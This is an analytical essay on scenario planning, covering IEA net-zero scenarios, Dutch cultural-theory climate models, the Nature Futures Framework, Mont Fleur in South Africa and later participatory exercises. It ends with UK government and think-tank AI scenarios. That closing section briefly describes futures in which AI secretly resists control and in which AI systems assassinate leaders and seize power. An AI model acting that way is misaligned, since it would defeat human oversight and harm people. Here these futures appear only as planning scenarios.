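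The 2026 Outlook, published on 19 November, kept the net-zero scenario and the other two main scenarios from the year before, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*, for Carbon Brief. It also added an "Additional Response Case", in which governments respond to the war in Iran and the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz by electrifying faster. Oil demand in 2035 is 4.4 million barrels a day lower in this case than under stated policies. The reduction comes from governments wanting secure supplies and doesn't depend on their concern about the climate.

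The net-zero scenario still reaches net zero in 2050, but it now allows more warming. Peak warming has risen from just below 1.6°C in the 2024 edition to about 1.7°C. Warming stays above 1.5°C for several decades, and bringing it back down by 2100 depends on carbon removal technologies that are unproven at large scale. The IEA explains these changes openly, but a reader who sees "net zero by 2050" in every edition could easily miss them.

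The agency also reports that the scenario meets "the 35% electrification target by 2035", which refers to electricity's share of energy use. Governments discussed this target at the UN climate conference in Antalya that month but did not adopt it. The IEA can cite the Paris Agreement when critics object to the 1.5°C limit, but it has no such agreement to cite for the electrification target.

### Whose authority the scenario carries

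Governments can easily repeat a promise for 2050 until somebody works out what it would require this year. The IEA's roadmap did this for Australia, a member that was planning to expand its coal and gas production. Energy News Bulletin's *Net zero requires "immediate" halt of new fossil fuel projects* called the analysis "directly at odds" with those plans. Other members had asked the agency for help in meeting their Paris goals. If the IEA dropped the scenario because one member rejects net zero, the rest would lose information they wanted and helped to pay for.

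The case against the scenario starts from the agency's reputation. The "no new fields" finding attracted attention largely because it came from an organisation that had spent decades securing oil supplies. Member governments gave the IEA that standing for its work on energy security, and a member that rejects net zero might reasonably complain that the agency is using it to promote a goal the member doesn't share. The agency even writes in the front matter of *Net Zero by 2050* (2022), a summary for policymakers, that it "advocates policies" for reliable, affordable and sustainable energy. The choice of target is also open to objection, because many governments have promised voters independence from imported fuel, but none of the three main scenarios works backwards from that goal.

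The United States signed the Paris Agreement in 2016, under an earlier president, so it once accepted at least part of the goal behind the scenario. But the agreement does not set 2050 as the date for net-zero energy emissions, and a government can abandon a goal its predecessor accepted.

The case for keeping the scenario seems stronger, because members that want it would find it hard to replace, while those that dislike it can ignore it. But the IEA could do more to answer the complaint. It could say in each edition which governments asked for the scenario, and let them pay for it. It could also work backwards from its critics' goals, starting with independence from imports. And it could write findings such as "Governments that want net zero by 2050 can meet demand without new oil fields", which would make it harder for a headline writer to cut the condition and turn the finding into an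 order. Wright would probably still object, since he wants the scenario gone.

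## Climate and nature scenarios built on several sets of values

Even if the IEA worked backwards from its critics' goals, it would still calculate every route with one set of assumptions about technology, fuel and the climate. People who disagree about goals often disagree about those assumptions too. In the 1990s, researchers at RIVM, the Dutch public health and environment institute, built models that ran on three rival sets of goals and assumptions.

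The Dutch team was responding to an old dispute. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model of the world to project growth followed by collapse. A group at the University of Sussex replaced some of its assumptions with others that seemed equally plausible and got growth without limits. As Janssen and de Vries (1999) recount in *Global Modelling*, the Sussex group thought the original results mostly reflected what the modellers already believed: "Malthus in, Malthus out". The Dutch team concluded that if the data can't rule out rival assumptions, modellers should at least show what each one leads to.

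### Three worldviews from cultural theory

The team took its rival assumptions from cultural theory, which the anthropologist Michael Thompson and his colleagues had developed. According to this theory, beliefs about nature, human character and good management come in a few stable combinations. The modellers used three:

- Hierarchists believe that nature tolerates human use up to a limit and can collapse beyond it. People are born sinful, but good institutions can redeem them. Experts should therefore find the limit and authorities should enforce it.
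- Egalitarians believe that nature is fragile, and that people are born good but bad institutions corrupt them. Society should prevent damage in advance, mainly by needing less.
- Individualists believe that nature is plentiful and robust, and that people are self-seeking and won't change. It is best to leave them free and adapt to problems as they arise.

Thompson's favourite illustration was the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation that Shell and the British government had agreed to sink at sea. An analyst who recognised only markets and governments would have expected them to sink it. Greenpeace, which Thompson counted as egalitarian, intervened, and the Brent Spar went to a Norwegian fjord.

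### Turning beliefs into numbers

*The Battle of Perspectives* (Janssen, 1995) applied the three worldviews to a small model of the economy and the climate. The first four rows of the table below describe beliefs about how the world works, and the last two describe the management style.

| | Egalitarian | Hierarchist | Individualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming if carbon dioxide doubles | 5.5°C | 2.5°C | 0.5°C |
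| Damage from 3°C of warming | 32% of output | 1.3% of output | None |
| Cost of cutting emissions | Low | Moderate | High |
| Technical progress in the economy | Slow | Moderate | Fast |
| Investment policy | Only replace worn-out equipment | Aim for 1.5% growth a year | Aim for at least 2% growth a year |
| Years to halve fossil fuels' share of energy | 20 | 100, then fewer once warming passes 0.5°C | 1,000, then fewer if damage passes a threshold such as 1% of output |

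The damage from warming of Δ*T* degrees is

*D* = *θ*₁ × Δ*T*^*θ*₂

where *θ*₁ sets the scale and *θ*₂ determines how steeply damage rises. Janssen set *θ*₂ at 2 for hierarchists and 4 for egalitarians. If warming doubles, damage is four times as high in the hierarchists' world and sixteen times as high in the egalitarians'. A belief that nature is fragile has become an exponent.

### Nine combinations

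In this method, a utopia is a run in which the world works as its managers believe, and a dystopia is a run in which they are mistaken. Three worlds and three management styles give nine combinations, with the utopias on the diagonal. These are Janssen's results for the following century, with warming counted from the 1990s:

| Managers | Egalitarians are right about the world | Hierarchists are right | Individualists are right |
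|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Utopia: growth of about 1% a year, warming of about 1°C | Low growth, warming levels off | Low growth, and the money spent on replacing fossil fuels was wasted |
| Hierarchist | Consumption per head falls, warming exceeds 2.5°C | Utopia: growth of 1.5%, warming levels off at about 1.5°C | More growth and less warming than expected, but less growth than possible |
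| Individualist | The economy may collapse, warming exceeds 2.5°C | Consumption per head collapses, warming reaches 2.5°C | Utopia: growth above 2%, warming of 0.5°C |

The useful comparisons are within a column, where the assumptions about the planet stay the same and only the way it is managed changes. Comparing the three utopias to pick the best one is less useful because each assumes a different planet.

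Janssen found suitable growth targets, and the pace of the hierarchists' emission cuts, by experimenting until each utopia worked. The utopias therefore show that each set of beliefs is consistent with its policy, but not that anyone could achieve such a world.

Some of the disasters depend on the decision rules as well as the climate. If individualist managers invest 20% of output and get 1% growth when they want 2%, Janssen's rule makes them double investment to 40%, which cuts consumption from 80% of output to 60%. If growth still falls short, they invest even more, up to 100% of output. Real politicians would abandon a growth target long before people had nothing left to consume.

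### A larger model with the same worldviews

The same institute applied the method on a larger scale in TARGETS, a model that also covers population, health, food, water and land. De Vries, Rotmans and colleagues compare its utopias and dystopias in *Global Change*, the closing chapter of the team's 1997 book. The individualist utopia has more than 13 billion people in 2100, with an average income of about $41,000. The egalitarian one has 8 billion people with an average income of about $7,000, according to the book's energy chapter, *Energy Systems in Transition* (de Vries, Beusen and Janssen, 1997).

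People in the egalitarian utopia consume far less than those in the individualist one, but their world ends the century with less unused farmland, clean water and cheap fuel because the modellers started them on a planet with fewer resources. Anyone who compared the two utopias directly might wrongly conclude that consuming more is better for the environment.

In one dystopia, nicknamed the "egalitarian nightmare", people who believe in growth run a fragile world, which faces serious food and water shortages by 2050. In another, the "individualist regret", cautious managers run a robust world and miss enormous opportunities. Climate change is hardly noticeable there, but people are poorer and die earlier than in the egalitarians' own utopia.

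De Vries, Beusen and Janssen chose the energy assumptions of the hierarchist utopia to reproduce important parts of a standard IPCC scenario. In TARGETS, a scenario that many readers would have taken for the neutral baseline therefore represented one worldview among three. The cost-minimising pathways in later IPCC reports would probably also count as hierarchist, since de Vries and colleagues describe hierarchists as people who want cost calculations to support decisions.

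### Managers who change their minds

A dystopia can last a century only if nobody notices the mistake, so Janssen also ran the small model with 50 decision-makers who learn. Each holds a mixture of the three worldviews. Every year they compare measured warming with what they expected and move away from worldviews whose predictions were poor.

Learning helps, but slowly enough that warming in the fragile world still reaches about 2.5°C in *An Evolutionary Integrated Modeling Approach* (Janssen, 1999), which averages 100 runs for each kind of world. Janssen and de Vries found that emissions stay close together in all three worlds until the middle of the century, so the evidence that should settle the argument arrives after decades of emissions. In another experiment, unrelated cooling hides the warming until 2050, the managers relax, and warming by 2100 is about 1°C higher than it otherwise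 would be. Geisendorf later updated the model in *The impact of personal beliefs on climate change* (2016), again placing decision-makers in worlds that do or don't match their beliefs.

The calculation also shows how hard it is to treat rival views evenly. Janssen obtained the policy of a mixed group by averaging what each worldview wants. Suppose that the mixture is 50% hierarchist, 30% egalitarian and 20% individualist. The average time to halve fossil fuels' share is then

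0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 256 years.

Without the individualists it would be 70 years, so a fifth of the group has more than tripled it. If we average the speed of the transition instead of its length, the answer is

1 / (0.5/100 + 0.3/20 + 0.2/1,000) ≈ 50 years.

Both calculations use the same opinions, but the first gives most influence to whoever wants to go slowest and the second to whoever wants to go fastest. Readers could easily mistake the choice between them for a technical detail.

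### Are three worldviews enough?

Cultural theory has two more types, the fatalist and the autonomous, which the modellers left out because these types are not "active". Leaving them out makes sense for a model of policymakers, but a policy that relies on public cooperation can fail if many people think nothing they do will matter.

Real people also mix the worldviews. De Vries and colleagues admit that their descriptions are caricatures and point out that egalitarians often hold beliefs that fit together badly. For example, if cheap oil and gas are about to run out and clean technology is improving fast, emissions should not rise as high as egalitarians fear. The chapter cites Lovins for the egalitarian expectation of low energy demand, but his opposition to coercion should appeal to individualists.

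If each of the four beliefs in Janssen's table can take any of its three values independently, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible worlds. Pairing each world with one of three management styles gives 243 combinations, of which the standard table contains nine. It leaves out, for example, a future in which the climate is very sensitive but markets solve the problem quickly.

Combining factual assumptions with values in a scenario causes more trouble as the facts become clearer. Carbon dioxide in the air is now roughly 50% above its pre-industrial level. In Janssen's model, the eventual warming from this increase equals the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide multiplied by log₂(1.5), or about 0.58. That gives 0.3°C for the individualists' world, 1.5°C for the hierarchists' and 3.2°C for the egalitarians'. Human-caused warming had already reached 1.37°C by 2025, so the individualists' figure is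 far too low. The egalitarians' figure is harder to reject on this evidence alone, because the oceans delay part of the warming.

People can stop believing that the climate is robust and still value personal freedom and economic growth. They might then support a carbon price but oppose most regulation. TARGETS would be more useful now if its users could change the climate assumption without changing the rest of the worldview.

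### Three ways of valuing nature

The Nature Futures Framework comes closer to separating values from facts. It originated with IPBES, the intergovernmental panel that assesses research on biodiversity as the IPCC does for climate. Many of the scenarios available to it came from climate research and treated nature mainly as something that economic growth damages. IPBES wanted scenarios in which nature recovers, so in 2017 it invited 73 people from 31 countries to a workshop in Auckland, New Zealand, where they described futures they would welcome.

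Experts compared these visions at later workshops and found that the participants valued nature for different reasons. They arranged the reasons as the corners of a triangle:

- "Nature for Nature": species and wild places matter in themselves.
- "Nature for Society": nature matters because of what it provides, such as food, clean water and flood protection.
- "Nature as Culture": what matters is people's relationship with particular places and species, including their traditions and identity.

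A scenario's place in the triangle depends on how much weight each reason has in it. For example, a plan for a river delta that removes the dykes and keeps people out would be near the first corner. A plan that restores marshes where they will protect the most houses from floods would be near the second. A plan that lets the families who have always cut reeds in the delta manage it by their own rules would be near the third. If the flood-protection plan also closed part of the marsh to visitors to protect nesting birds, it would move towards the first corner.

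Governments welcomed the foundations of the framework at an IPBES meeting in 2022. Researchers have used it to draw up land-use scenarios for Europe and to discuss the future of a coastal national park in the Netherlands. Applications like these can show where people support the same action for different reasons. For example, if all three plans for the delta keep the same marsh, planners can protect it without settling why it matters.

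Every point in the triangle is meant to be a good future, so the framework has no dystopias. It doesn't show that a plan for the delta might fail because the marsh does not stop floods. Janssen's table is better at showing the consequences of being wrong, while the triangle is better at showing that people who accept the same facts can still want different things. The triangle also has no corner for someone who would rather drain the marsh and build a port, although many disputes about nature involve such people.

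### Does showing disagreement help anyone decide?

Rotmans and van Asselt (2001), developers of TARGETS, report in *Uncertainty in integrated assessment modelling* that other modellers, policymakers and the public all found its results hard to interpret. Officials still have to choose one policy, even when they receive nine answers about what will happen.

The table can narrow the choice a little. De Vries and colleagues concluded that governments that favour an individualist style should heed environmentalists' warnings, because that style does the most harm if the world turns out to be fragile. Egalitarian management avoids collapse in all three of Janssen's worlds, so a government that wanted to avoid the worst outcome would choose it.

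This is good advice for a cautious government, but caution is part of the egalitarian worldview. In the team's summary, egalitarians avoid risk, hierarchists accept some and individualists seek it. An individualist could reply that an economy growing by 2% a year is about seven times as large after a century, while one growing by 1% is less than three times as large, and that poor people would bear much of the loss. The worst-case rule also leaves out how likely each world is, which matters a great deal now that one of the three looks impossible. The table is most useful for finding out which belief a policy depends on. Researchers can then test that belief, and the government can look for a policy that would still work if the belief were wrong.

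### Power and taste

Critics object that such frameworks treat conflicts over power as differences of taste. TARGETS is open to this charge. The energy chapter lists suspicion of large energy companies as an egalitarian attitude, but the team did not model whether those companies have enough money and influence to block a policy. In Janssen's nine combinations, a single manager governs the whole planet and never has to win a vote or pay compensation.

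The nature triangle has a similar weakness. Suppose a government evicted a village to create a national park, and the villagers want their land back. Placing them near "Nature as Culture" records that they value the land differently from the park's managers, but leaves out that the government took it from them.

The developers accept part of the criticism. Janssen proposed adding decision-makers with different interests, costs and ability to influence others. Rotmans and van Asselt called the typology rigid and wrote that a wider group should have helped interpret the uncertainties, because the team had allowed only scientific interpretations. The Nature Futures Framework likewise presents its triangle as a flexible starting point that local groups can adapt.

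Taking part lets people describe their own values instead of having a modeller assign them a type. This is an improvement, but it doesn't give them any say in what happens next. A forestry ministry can attend the workshop, agree that the villagers have a special relationship with the forest, and still sell the logging rights.

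## Scenarios written by political opponents in South Africa

In 1991 and 1992, a group met at Mont Fleur, a conference centre outside Cape Town, to write scenarios. Unlike villagers at a forestry ministry's workshop, who usually have no power over the forest, some members of the group were about to gain a great deal of power. One of them, Trevor Manuel, then head of economic planning at the African National Congress (ANC), became finance minister in 1996.

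The government released Nelson Mandela in February 1990 and legalised the ANC, the rival Pan Africanist Congress (PAC) and the Communist Party. The first elections open to all races took place in April 1994. In between, parties, unions and companies set up dozens of forums to discuss schools, housing and the constitution, and Mont Fleur was the one that used scenarios.

### Who took part and what they could discuss

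In mid-1991 Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, was asked to organise another big conference on South Africa's economic future. He wanted to try something different. He consulted members of the ANC and PAC and, with the political scientist Vincent Maphai, put together a team of 22. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner at the oil company Shell, ran the discussions, and a German foundation and the Swiss development agency paid for them.

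The team's report, reprinted in Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992), lists the members. They included Manuel and his ANC colleague Tito Mboweni, the PAC economist Mosebyane Malatsi, the trade unionist Mahlomola Skosana, Johann Liebenberg of the Chamber of Mines, and several academics and company directors. All took part in a personal capacity, so nothing they said committed their organisations.

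The team was less politically balanced than its later fame suggests, and its own report calls it "left-of-center". No National Party politician was a member, although one member was a businessman on the president's economic advisory council. Kahane later regretted that nobody came from the Inkatha Freedom Party, an important opponent of the ANC. Even so, the team included a mining executive and a socialist, who had more to disagree about than the opponents of nuclear weapons in Horizon 2045.

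Kahane's main rule was that participants should discuss what could happen, not what they wanted. Anyone who disliked a story had to show that it was implausible or inconsistent. In one early story, the Chinese Red Army helped liberate South Africa. The team dropped it as implausible, without having to debate whether anyone would welcome the Chinese. An ANC member proposed "The Chilean Option", in which a repressive government makes the economy grow. Its subtitle parodied the ANC's slogan, "Growth through Redistribution". Kahane thought that this idea could not have been discussed in a normal left-wing party debate, but could be at Mont Fleur because it was presented only as a story.

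The team met for three workshops of three days each. It began with 30 stories and cut them to nine, then to four by the end of the second workshop.

### Four scenarios from three questions

The four scenarios branch off at three successive questions: whether negotiations produce a settlement, whether the transition is rapid and decisive, and whether the new government's policies are sustainable.

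| Scenario | Where it branches off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | There is no settlement | The government forms a "moderate alliance" without the liberation movements and suppresses resistance. Money and skilled people leave, and talks probably resume in worse conditions |
| Lame Duck | There is a settlement, but the transition is slow | A coalition hampered by minority vetoes can agree on little. Investors wait to see what will replace it |
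| Icarus | The transition is fast, but policies are unsustainable | A spending spree brings a year or two of spectacular growth, then inflation, collapse and probably authoritarian rule |
| Flight of the Flamingos | The transition is fast and policies are sustainable | Growth starts slowly but averages close to 5% a year, and the incomes of the poor rise fastest |

The team wrote Ostrich in March 1992, ten days after white voters overwhelmingly backed negotiations in a referendum. Most observers then expected an interim government within months, and the team thought many audiences would have rejected the scenario. Negotiations ran into trouble in May. The University of the Western Cape's *Future options for SA to go public* (1992) announced a press launch for 27 August, and by then Ostrich looked uncomfortably close to actual events.

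### How values came back in

Kahane's rule kept preferences out of the discussion of what was plausible, but three of the four stories end in failure and only one in success, as their names make obvious. F. W. de Klerk, the president, reportedly responded to the team's work by saying "I am not an Ostrich", apparently taking that scenario's name as an accusation.

Flight of the Flamingos was therefore a normative scenario in practice, although the team insisted that it was not a blueprint. Members agreed that it required a bill of rights, proportional representation, a market-oriented economy, disciplined budgets and more social spending. They disagreed about where it should lead. Some expected it to prepare the way for a more radical left-wing programme and some for a freer market, while others thought South Africans might like the result enough to keep it. Rob Davies, a left-wing academic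 on the team, wrote that its gains could create favourable conditions for the deeper changes socialists wanted. A mining executive could support the same ten years as a step towards a freer market.

The agreement was also vague about the most important limits. A settlement needed some temporary guarantees for the old elite, but too many would produce Lame Duck. The poor needed more public spending, though too much of it would lead to Icarus. The team called both boundaries blurred and admitted that it didn't know how much the country could spend before it crashed, so people who wanted Flamingos could still disagree about budgets.

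The questions also leave out an important future, in which a government could control its deficit while the poorest people gained nothing. The last question asks only whether policies are sustainable, and a "yes" leads straight to "inclusive democracy and growth". A Daily Maverick retrospective credited Flamingos with foreseeing the fiscal prudence and growth of the Mandela and Mbeki years. But *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (Galer, 2004) cites the critic Ashwin Desai, who held that the new economic policies had left the poorest 40% of households worse off. If Desai was right, none of the team's scenarios described what happened.

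Even the numbers in Flamingos are optimistic. The incomes of the better-off grow by 1% to 3% a year and those of the poorer classes by 6% to 9%. If we take the middle of each range and call the poorer classes' share of total income *s*, then growth of 5% requires

2(1 − *s*) + 7.5*s* = 5, so *s* ≈ 0.55.

The poorer classes would need to receive more than half of all income, on average over the decade. Even at the top of both ranges, they would need a third. This is a large assumption, because the team listed the country's large income gaps as part of the crisis.

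### Did Mont Fleur change the ANC's economic policy?

In 1996 Manuel's ministry introduced a strategy called Growth, Employment and Redistribution, or GEAR, which aimed to halve the government deficit by 1999 and relaxed controls on moving money abroad. Many people who had expected an ANC government to spend freely looked for an explanation, and Mont Fleur was a natural candidate.

The best-known evidence comes from Manuel, who told Kahane that the path from Mont Fleur to GEAR was "not a straight line" but that "a fair amount" of the policy went back to Mont Fleur. Thought Leader quotes this from one of Kahane's books. In another conversation, published by Kahane's consultancy, Reos Partners, Manuel called the project "exceedingly important". According to a 2000 study for the United Nations Development Programme, one could call Mont Fleur "a spectacular success", but Galer notes that the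 study relied mainly on interviews with participants. All of this evidence rests on participants' memories, often told to Kahane, who ran the workshops, after the country's transition had succeeded. It is good evidence that Mont Fleur made a lasting impression on participants, but much weaker evidence that ANC policy would have been different without it.

According to the report and Kahane's later introduction, the team published the scenarios as a newspaper insert, made a 30-minute video and presented the scenarios to more than 50 groups, including the national executives of the ANC and PAC. Kahane wrote that at least one party reconsidered its approach to the negotiations as a result, but he didn't name the party.

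Other evidence suggests that the ANC's economic thinking had begun to change earlier. Freund finds a willingness to take a moderate line in policy documents from before 1990. ANC figures had met the chairman of the South African mining giant Anglo American in Zambia in the mid-1980s, and Mboweni had met finance ministry representatives in Switzerland in 1989. Two projects that competed with Mont Fleur also reached ANC leaders. According to Galer, Anglo American presented its "High Road" and "Low Road" scenarios to at least 25,000 people, and two financial companies, Nedcor and Old Mutual, presented theirs to more than 45,000.

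The ANC had not settled its policy after Mont Fleur either. Bond recounts in *Elite Transition* that in November 1993 an ANC-linked group of left-leaning economists published a rival programme that gave the state a larger role. That month one of the group's leaders publicly opposed making the central bank independent. Mboweni rebuked him within hours, but a few days later the ANC's national executive overruled Mboweni.

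Bond, one of Mont Fleur's harshest critics, dates the ANC economics department's turn towards caution to 1990, when Manuel took it over. If that is right, Manuel was already moving that way a year before the first workshop. Mont Fleur probably had a modest effect, giving people who already favoured caution a memorable way to defend it. Its vocabulary was still in use in 2024, when the Mail & Guardian compared worries about the cost of national health insurance to the Icarus scenario.

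### Did an elite narrow the options?

Bond called the contest between the four scenarios "rigged from the start". He thought its real target was "Growth through Redistribution", which the team had portrayed as Icarus, the boy who flies too near the sun. He said scenario exercises drew in political leaders and tamed their radical advisers, while dissenters stayed outside. Africa Is Country's *The future of white South Africa* (2014) adds that the ideas were shared over a glass or two of wine in a town surrounded by wine estates.

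Kahane pointed out that the team included several of the left's most influential economists, so business had not simply imposed the warning about Icarus. The report supports the warning with examples of left-wing politicians abroad who regretted trying to do too much. Nicaragua's health minister under the Sandinistas admitted that her government had believed it could do more than was possible, and Michael Manley, a former Jamaican prime minister, said that his government had tried "to do too many things". Galer concedes "some truth" in the claim that companies used scenarios to promote business-friendly policies, but replies that the process can give people with very different views a common language, whether or not the economics is sound.

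Galer's reply is a better defence of the conversation than of the scenarios. The team had good reason to warn against a budget deficit well above 10%, and doing so didn't betray the poor. But the warning doesn't show that a deficit of, say, 6% would be ruinous, and a reader who knew only the four stories could easily dismiss any ambitious spending plan as another Icarus. The critics are right about this. The team could have answered them by adding a fifth scenario in which a government spends heavily but carefully and succeeds, or at least by explaining why it thought that was impossible.

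### Colombia and Guatemala

Kahane later turned the approach into a general method called transformative scenario planning. The first step in his handbook is to convene a team "from across the whole system". In his introduction to the Mont Fleur report, he wrote that a group may move from discussing what might happen to discussing what its members want and then what they will do, but must keep these stages carefully separate.

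During Colombia's war, the Destino Colombia project brought together soldiers, trade unionists, business people, clergy, peasants, indigenous activists and insurgents from several groups to plan scenarios for the country. The team held three workshops in 1997 and presented the results around Colombia over the next two years. In the paper *Destino Colombia*, researchers at the Universidad de los Andes concluded that the project built trust between people with very different lives and had a decisive effect on them personally, but had little effect on public policy. They recommended that future projects find partners in national and regional institutions and plan how to continue after the workshops.

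In *New Stories Can Generate New Realities*, published in The Systems Thinker, Kahane reports that observers pronounced the project dormant or dead in 2004, and describes hearing stories of its continuing influence in 2007. Both could be true, since people can remember a workshop long after the project has ended. But if supporters can count any later improvement as a delayed effect, no outcome could show that the method had failed.

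Guatemala tried a similar exercise after its civil war. Díez Pinto describes in *Visión Guatemala 1998-2000* how a group that included a retired general and a former guerrilla wrote one bad future, one mixed and one good. They based the good one on the peace accords that the government and the rebels had signed in 1996. The scenarios were meant to help carry out the accords, and one of the organisers said that former guerrillas could not have taken part had the accords not been signed.

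### Scenarios for drug policy

In 2012 the presidents of the Americas asked the Organization of American States (OAS) to explore new approaches to illegal drugs. The organisers interviewed 75 leaders and invited 46 people from fields such as security, health and business to write scenarios, according to Reos Partners, which helped run the project. The team met in Panama City for seven days in all. The result, OAS's *Scenarios for the Drug Problem in the Americas* (2013), describes four futures up to 2025:

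- In "Together", countries strengthen their police and courts and cooperate more closely.
- In "Pathways", some countries experiment with decriminalising or legalising drugs.
- In "Resilience", governments invest in communities, education and health.
- "Disruption" warns of states falling under the influence of drug traffickers.

Mont Fleur had one success and three failures, whereas this set has three possible responses and one failure. The International Drug Policy Consortium noted that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, so a government can combine better courts with better schools. The exercise mostly widened the debate. The UK government (2013) reported that many people saw the report as groundbreaking because it treated decriminalisation and legalisation as legitimate options.

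Readers still interpreted the OAS drug policy scenarios according to their own values. Members of the Global Commission on Drug Policy, a group of prominent reformers, wrote in HuffPost that fortunately none of the scenarios called for the status quo. But Truthout's *Intriguing results from the OAS drug policy scenario workshop* described one of them, "Together", as the status quo. Drug reformers and a police chief could both welcome that scenario, the reformers as a move away from repression and the police chief as a continuation of existing policy.

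The OAS project probably made it easier for officials to discuss legalisation in public, but it didn't start the movement towards it. The presidents commissioned the study when they were already looking for alternatives, and the Council on Foreign Relations observed that the study's options were based on what member countries and some American states were already doing. Reos Partners therefore claimed too much when it called the later changes in drug policy "a testament to the power of this methodology".

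### What the method seems to need

Four exercises are too few to prove which conditions matter, but the differences between them are suggestive. The South Africans expected to share whatever future came about. Le Roux wrote that they would "either fly together or crash together", and a mining company can't move its gold reefs to another country. With drug policy, by contrast, one country can legalise cannabis while its neighbour arrests people for it, so the OAS team could offer several responses without anyone having to agree on one.

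A stalemate also helps this kind of exercise. Anglo American's planners thought the South African state was militarily stronger but that neither side could end the violence by force, and the Mont Fleur team assumed the main parties were negotiating partly because they feared irreversible decline. In Colombia the war was escalating, so some armed groups probably still hoped to gain more by fighting than by talking.

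Participants then need constituencies that will listen to them when they return. Manuel could take a warning about overspending to the ANC, which would have distrusted the same warning from the Chamber of Mines. Kahane wanted people with influence in their own communities, whether or not they held office. Participants attend in a personal capacity, so they can speak freely but can't commit anyone else. A separate process has to turn their ideas into decisions, and South Africa had one in the constitutional negotiations under way at the same time.

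Kahane also wanted participants to be open-minded and "not fundamentalist". This criterion makes for better workshops, but it can exclude the people whose consent a settlement needs most. Inkatha had nobody at Mont Fleur, and it joined the 1994 election only about a week before the vote.

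## Government and institute scenarios that name no preferred AI future

At Mont Fleur, Kahane asked participants to discuss what could happen and to leave out what they wanted. Governments and research institutes have written AI scenarios under a similar rule, mostly so officials can test their plans against several futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI could develop by the end of the decade, without recommending any of them or estimating how likely they are. The office, which advises the British government on science, hopes departments will use them as a "shared baseline" for long-term planning.

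### Five futures for British officials

The scenarios combine different answers to six questions, which the office calls critical uncertainties because the answers are important but very hard to predict:

- Capability: how fast does AI improve, and at which tasks does it outperform people?
- Distribution and access: how many companies and countries can build leading systems, and who can afford to use them?
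- Security: does AI act as its developers and operators intend, and how much harm do malicious users cause?
- Adoption: how widely do people use AI, and how much do they let it do alone?
- Labour displacement: does AI mostly replace workers or mostly help them?
- Global cooperation: do countries agree on rules, or do they race each other?

Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every question. The ends of the scale are the most extreme outcomes the office considers plausible for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means much better AI than in 2026.

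| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation | Britain and the world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Progress slows after 2028, the AI market crashes, and growth barely rises |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Cheap downloadable models spread widely, and so do cyberattacks |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | The economy booms and people still supervise most work |
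| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Two American companies dominate, and unemployment reaches recession levels |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and secretly resists control |

The scores are rough. Slow Burn, for example, gets 3 for access in its own narrative and 2 in an annex.

The office first used this method in 2023, with five uncertainties. Taking only the two extremes of each gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, so a likely scenario could be left out.

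The scenarios leave out any British government response so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes. In Transformation Economy, only half of the workers whom AI replaces find new jobs, and many of those accept lower pay. A minister planning a retraining scheme could ask which jobs it would prepare people for in that scenario, and then in Augmented Growth, where unemployment stays stable.

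Governments other than Britain's do act in these scenarios. In Take-Off, the United States merges its leading AI companies into a public-private partnership and decides who may use their best systems. In Augmented Growth, allies including the European Union and the Five Eyes intelligence partners agree on safety standards. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so this scenario, the most attractive one, seems to include a British policy.

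### What changed from the 2023 set

The Government Office for Science wrote the first set of scenarios in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published them in April 2025 as *AI 2030 Scenarios*. The 2026 edition has new evidence and narratives throughout.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Companies find new uses for AI even though progress slows |
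| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and open models bring more benefits |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, because mass job losses require many firms to use AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, and parts of Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 |
| None | Augmented Growth | New |

The office deliberately left largely favourable futures out of the first set. Most of the experts it consulted thought governments would have to act to control the risks, so a world without new British policy had to be difficult. The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to balance risks and opportunities. It still warns of serious harm if governments do nothing, but an official could now point to a scenario in which Britain prospers while other countries do most of the work to control the risks.

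The office also gave labour displacement its own scale. It had been part of a broader question about how people use AI, which made it hard to describe a world where everyone uses AI and most people keep their jobs.

The 2026 scale also replaces "safety" with "security", which has a narrower definition. The 2023 definition of safety included whether AI "aligns to societal values", and biased decisions lowered the score. The 2026 scale measures whether AI acts as intended, whether people can control and understand it, and how much damage malicious users do. A recruitment system that rejects older applicants because its operator wants it to would have scored badly on the 2023 scale but could score well on the 2026 one.

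The title "AI Disappoints" also contained a value judgement. In 2023 the office commissioned a research company to discuss the scenarios with members of the public, and they preferred this one. "Society is still here, and jobs are still here," one participant said. In that scenario, AI mainly disappoints investors. The exercise was small and quick, and the office had written every scenario to be challenging, so it is weak evidence that the public wants slower progress. But it is a good reason to avoid a title that presents this future to officials as a failure.

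### Five scenarios with ten endings

*The future of AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, distinguishes futures mainly by whether AI speeds up its own development or progress levels off, and by whether a single actor dominates or many compete. Each of its five scenarios has two possible endings.

| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: AI reaches technical limits | A bright winter: AI becomes an ordinary, widely available tool | Decentralised mayhem: hackers remove the safeguards from an open model |
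| Big AI: a few American companies dominate | The agent economy: Europe builds a competitive alternative | Silicon blackmail: the companies suspend services in Europe to resist regulation |
| Diplomacy: an accident pushes governments to cooperate | Licensed utopia: a treaty licenses and taxes advanced AI | Unstable pause: the United States and China gradually abandon their restraint |
| Arms race: the United States and China treat AI as a weapon | Hot war: China invades Taiwan and automated systems retaliate within seconds | Multipolar world: a nuclear standoff leads to a truce that nobody can fully verify |
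| Take-off: AI improves itself | The cognitive revolution: AI brings abundance and runs most of society | Loss of control: AI systems assassinate leaders and take power |

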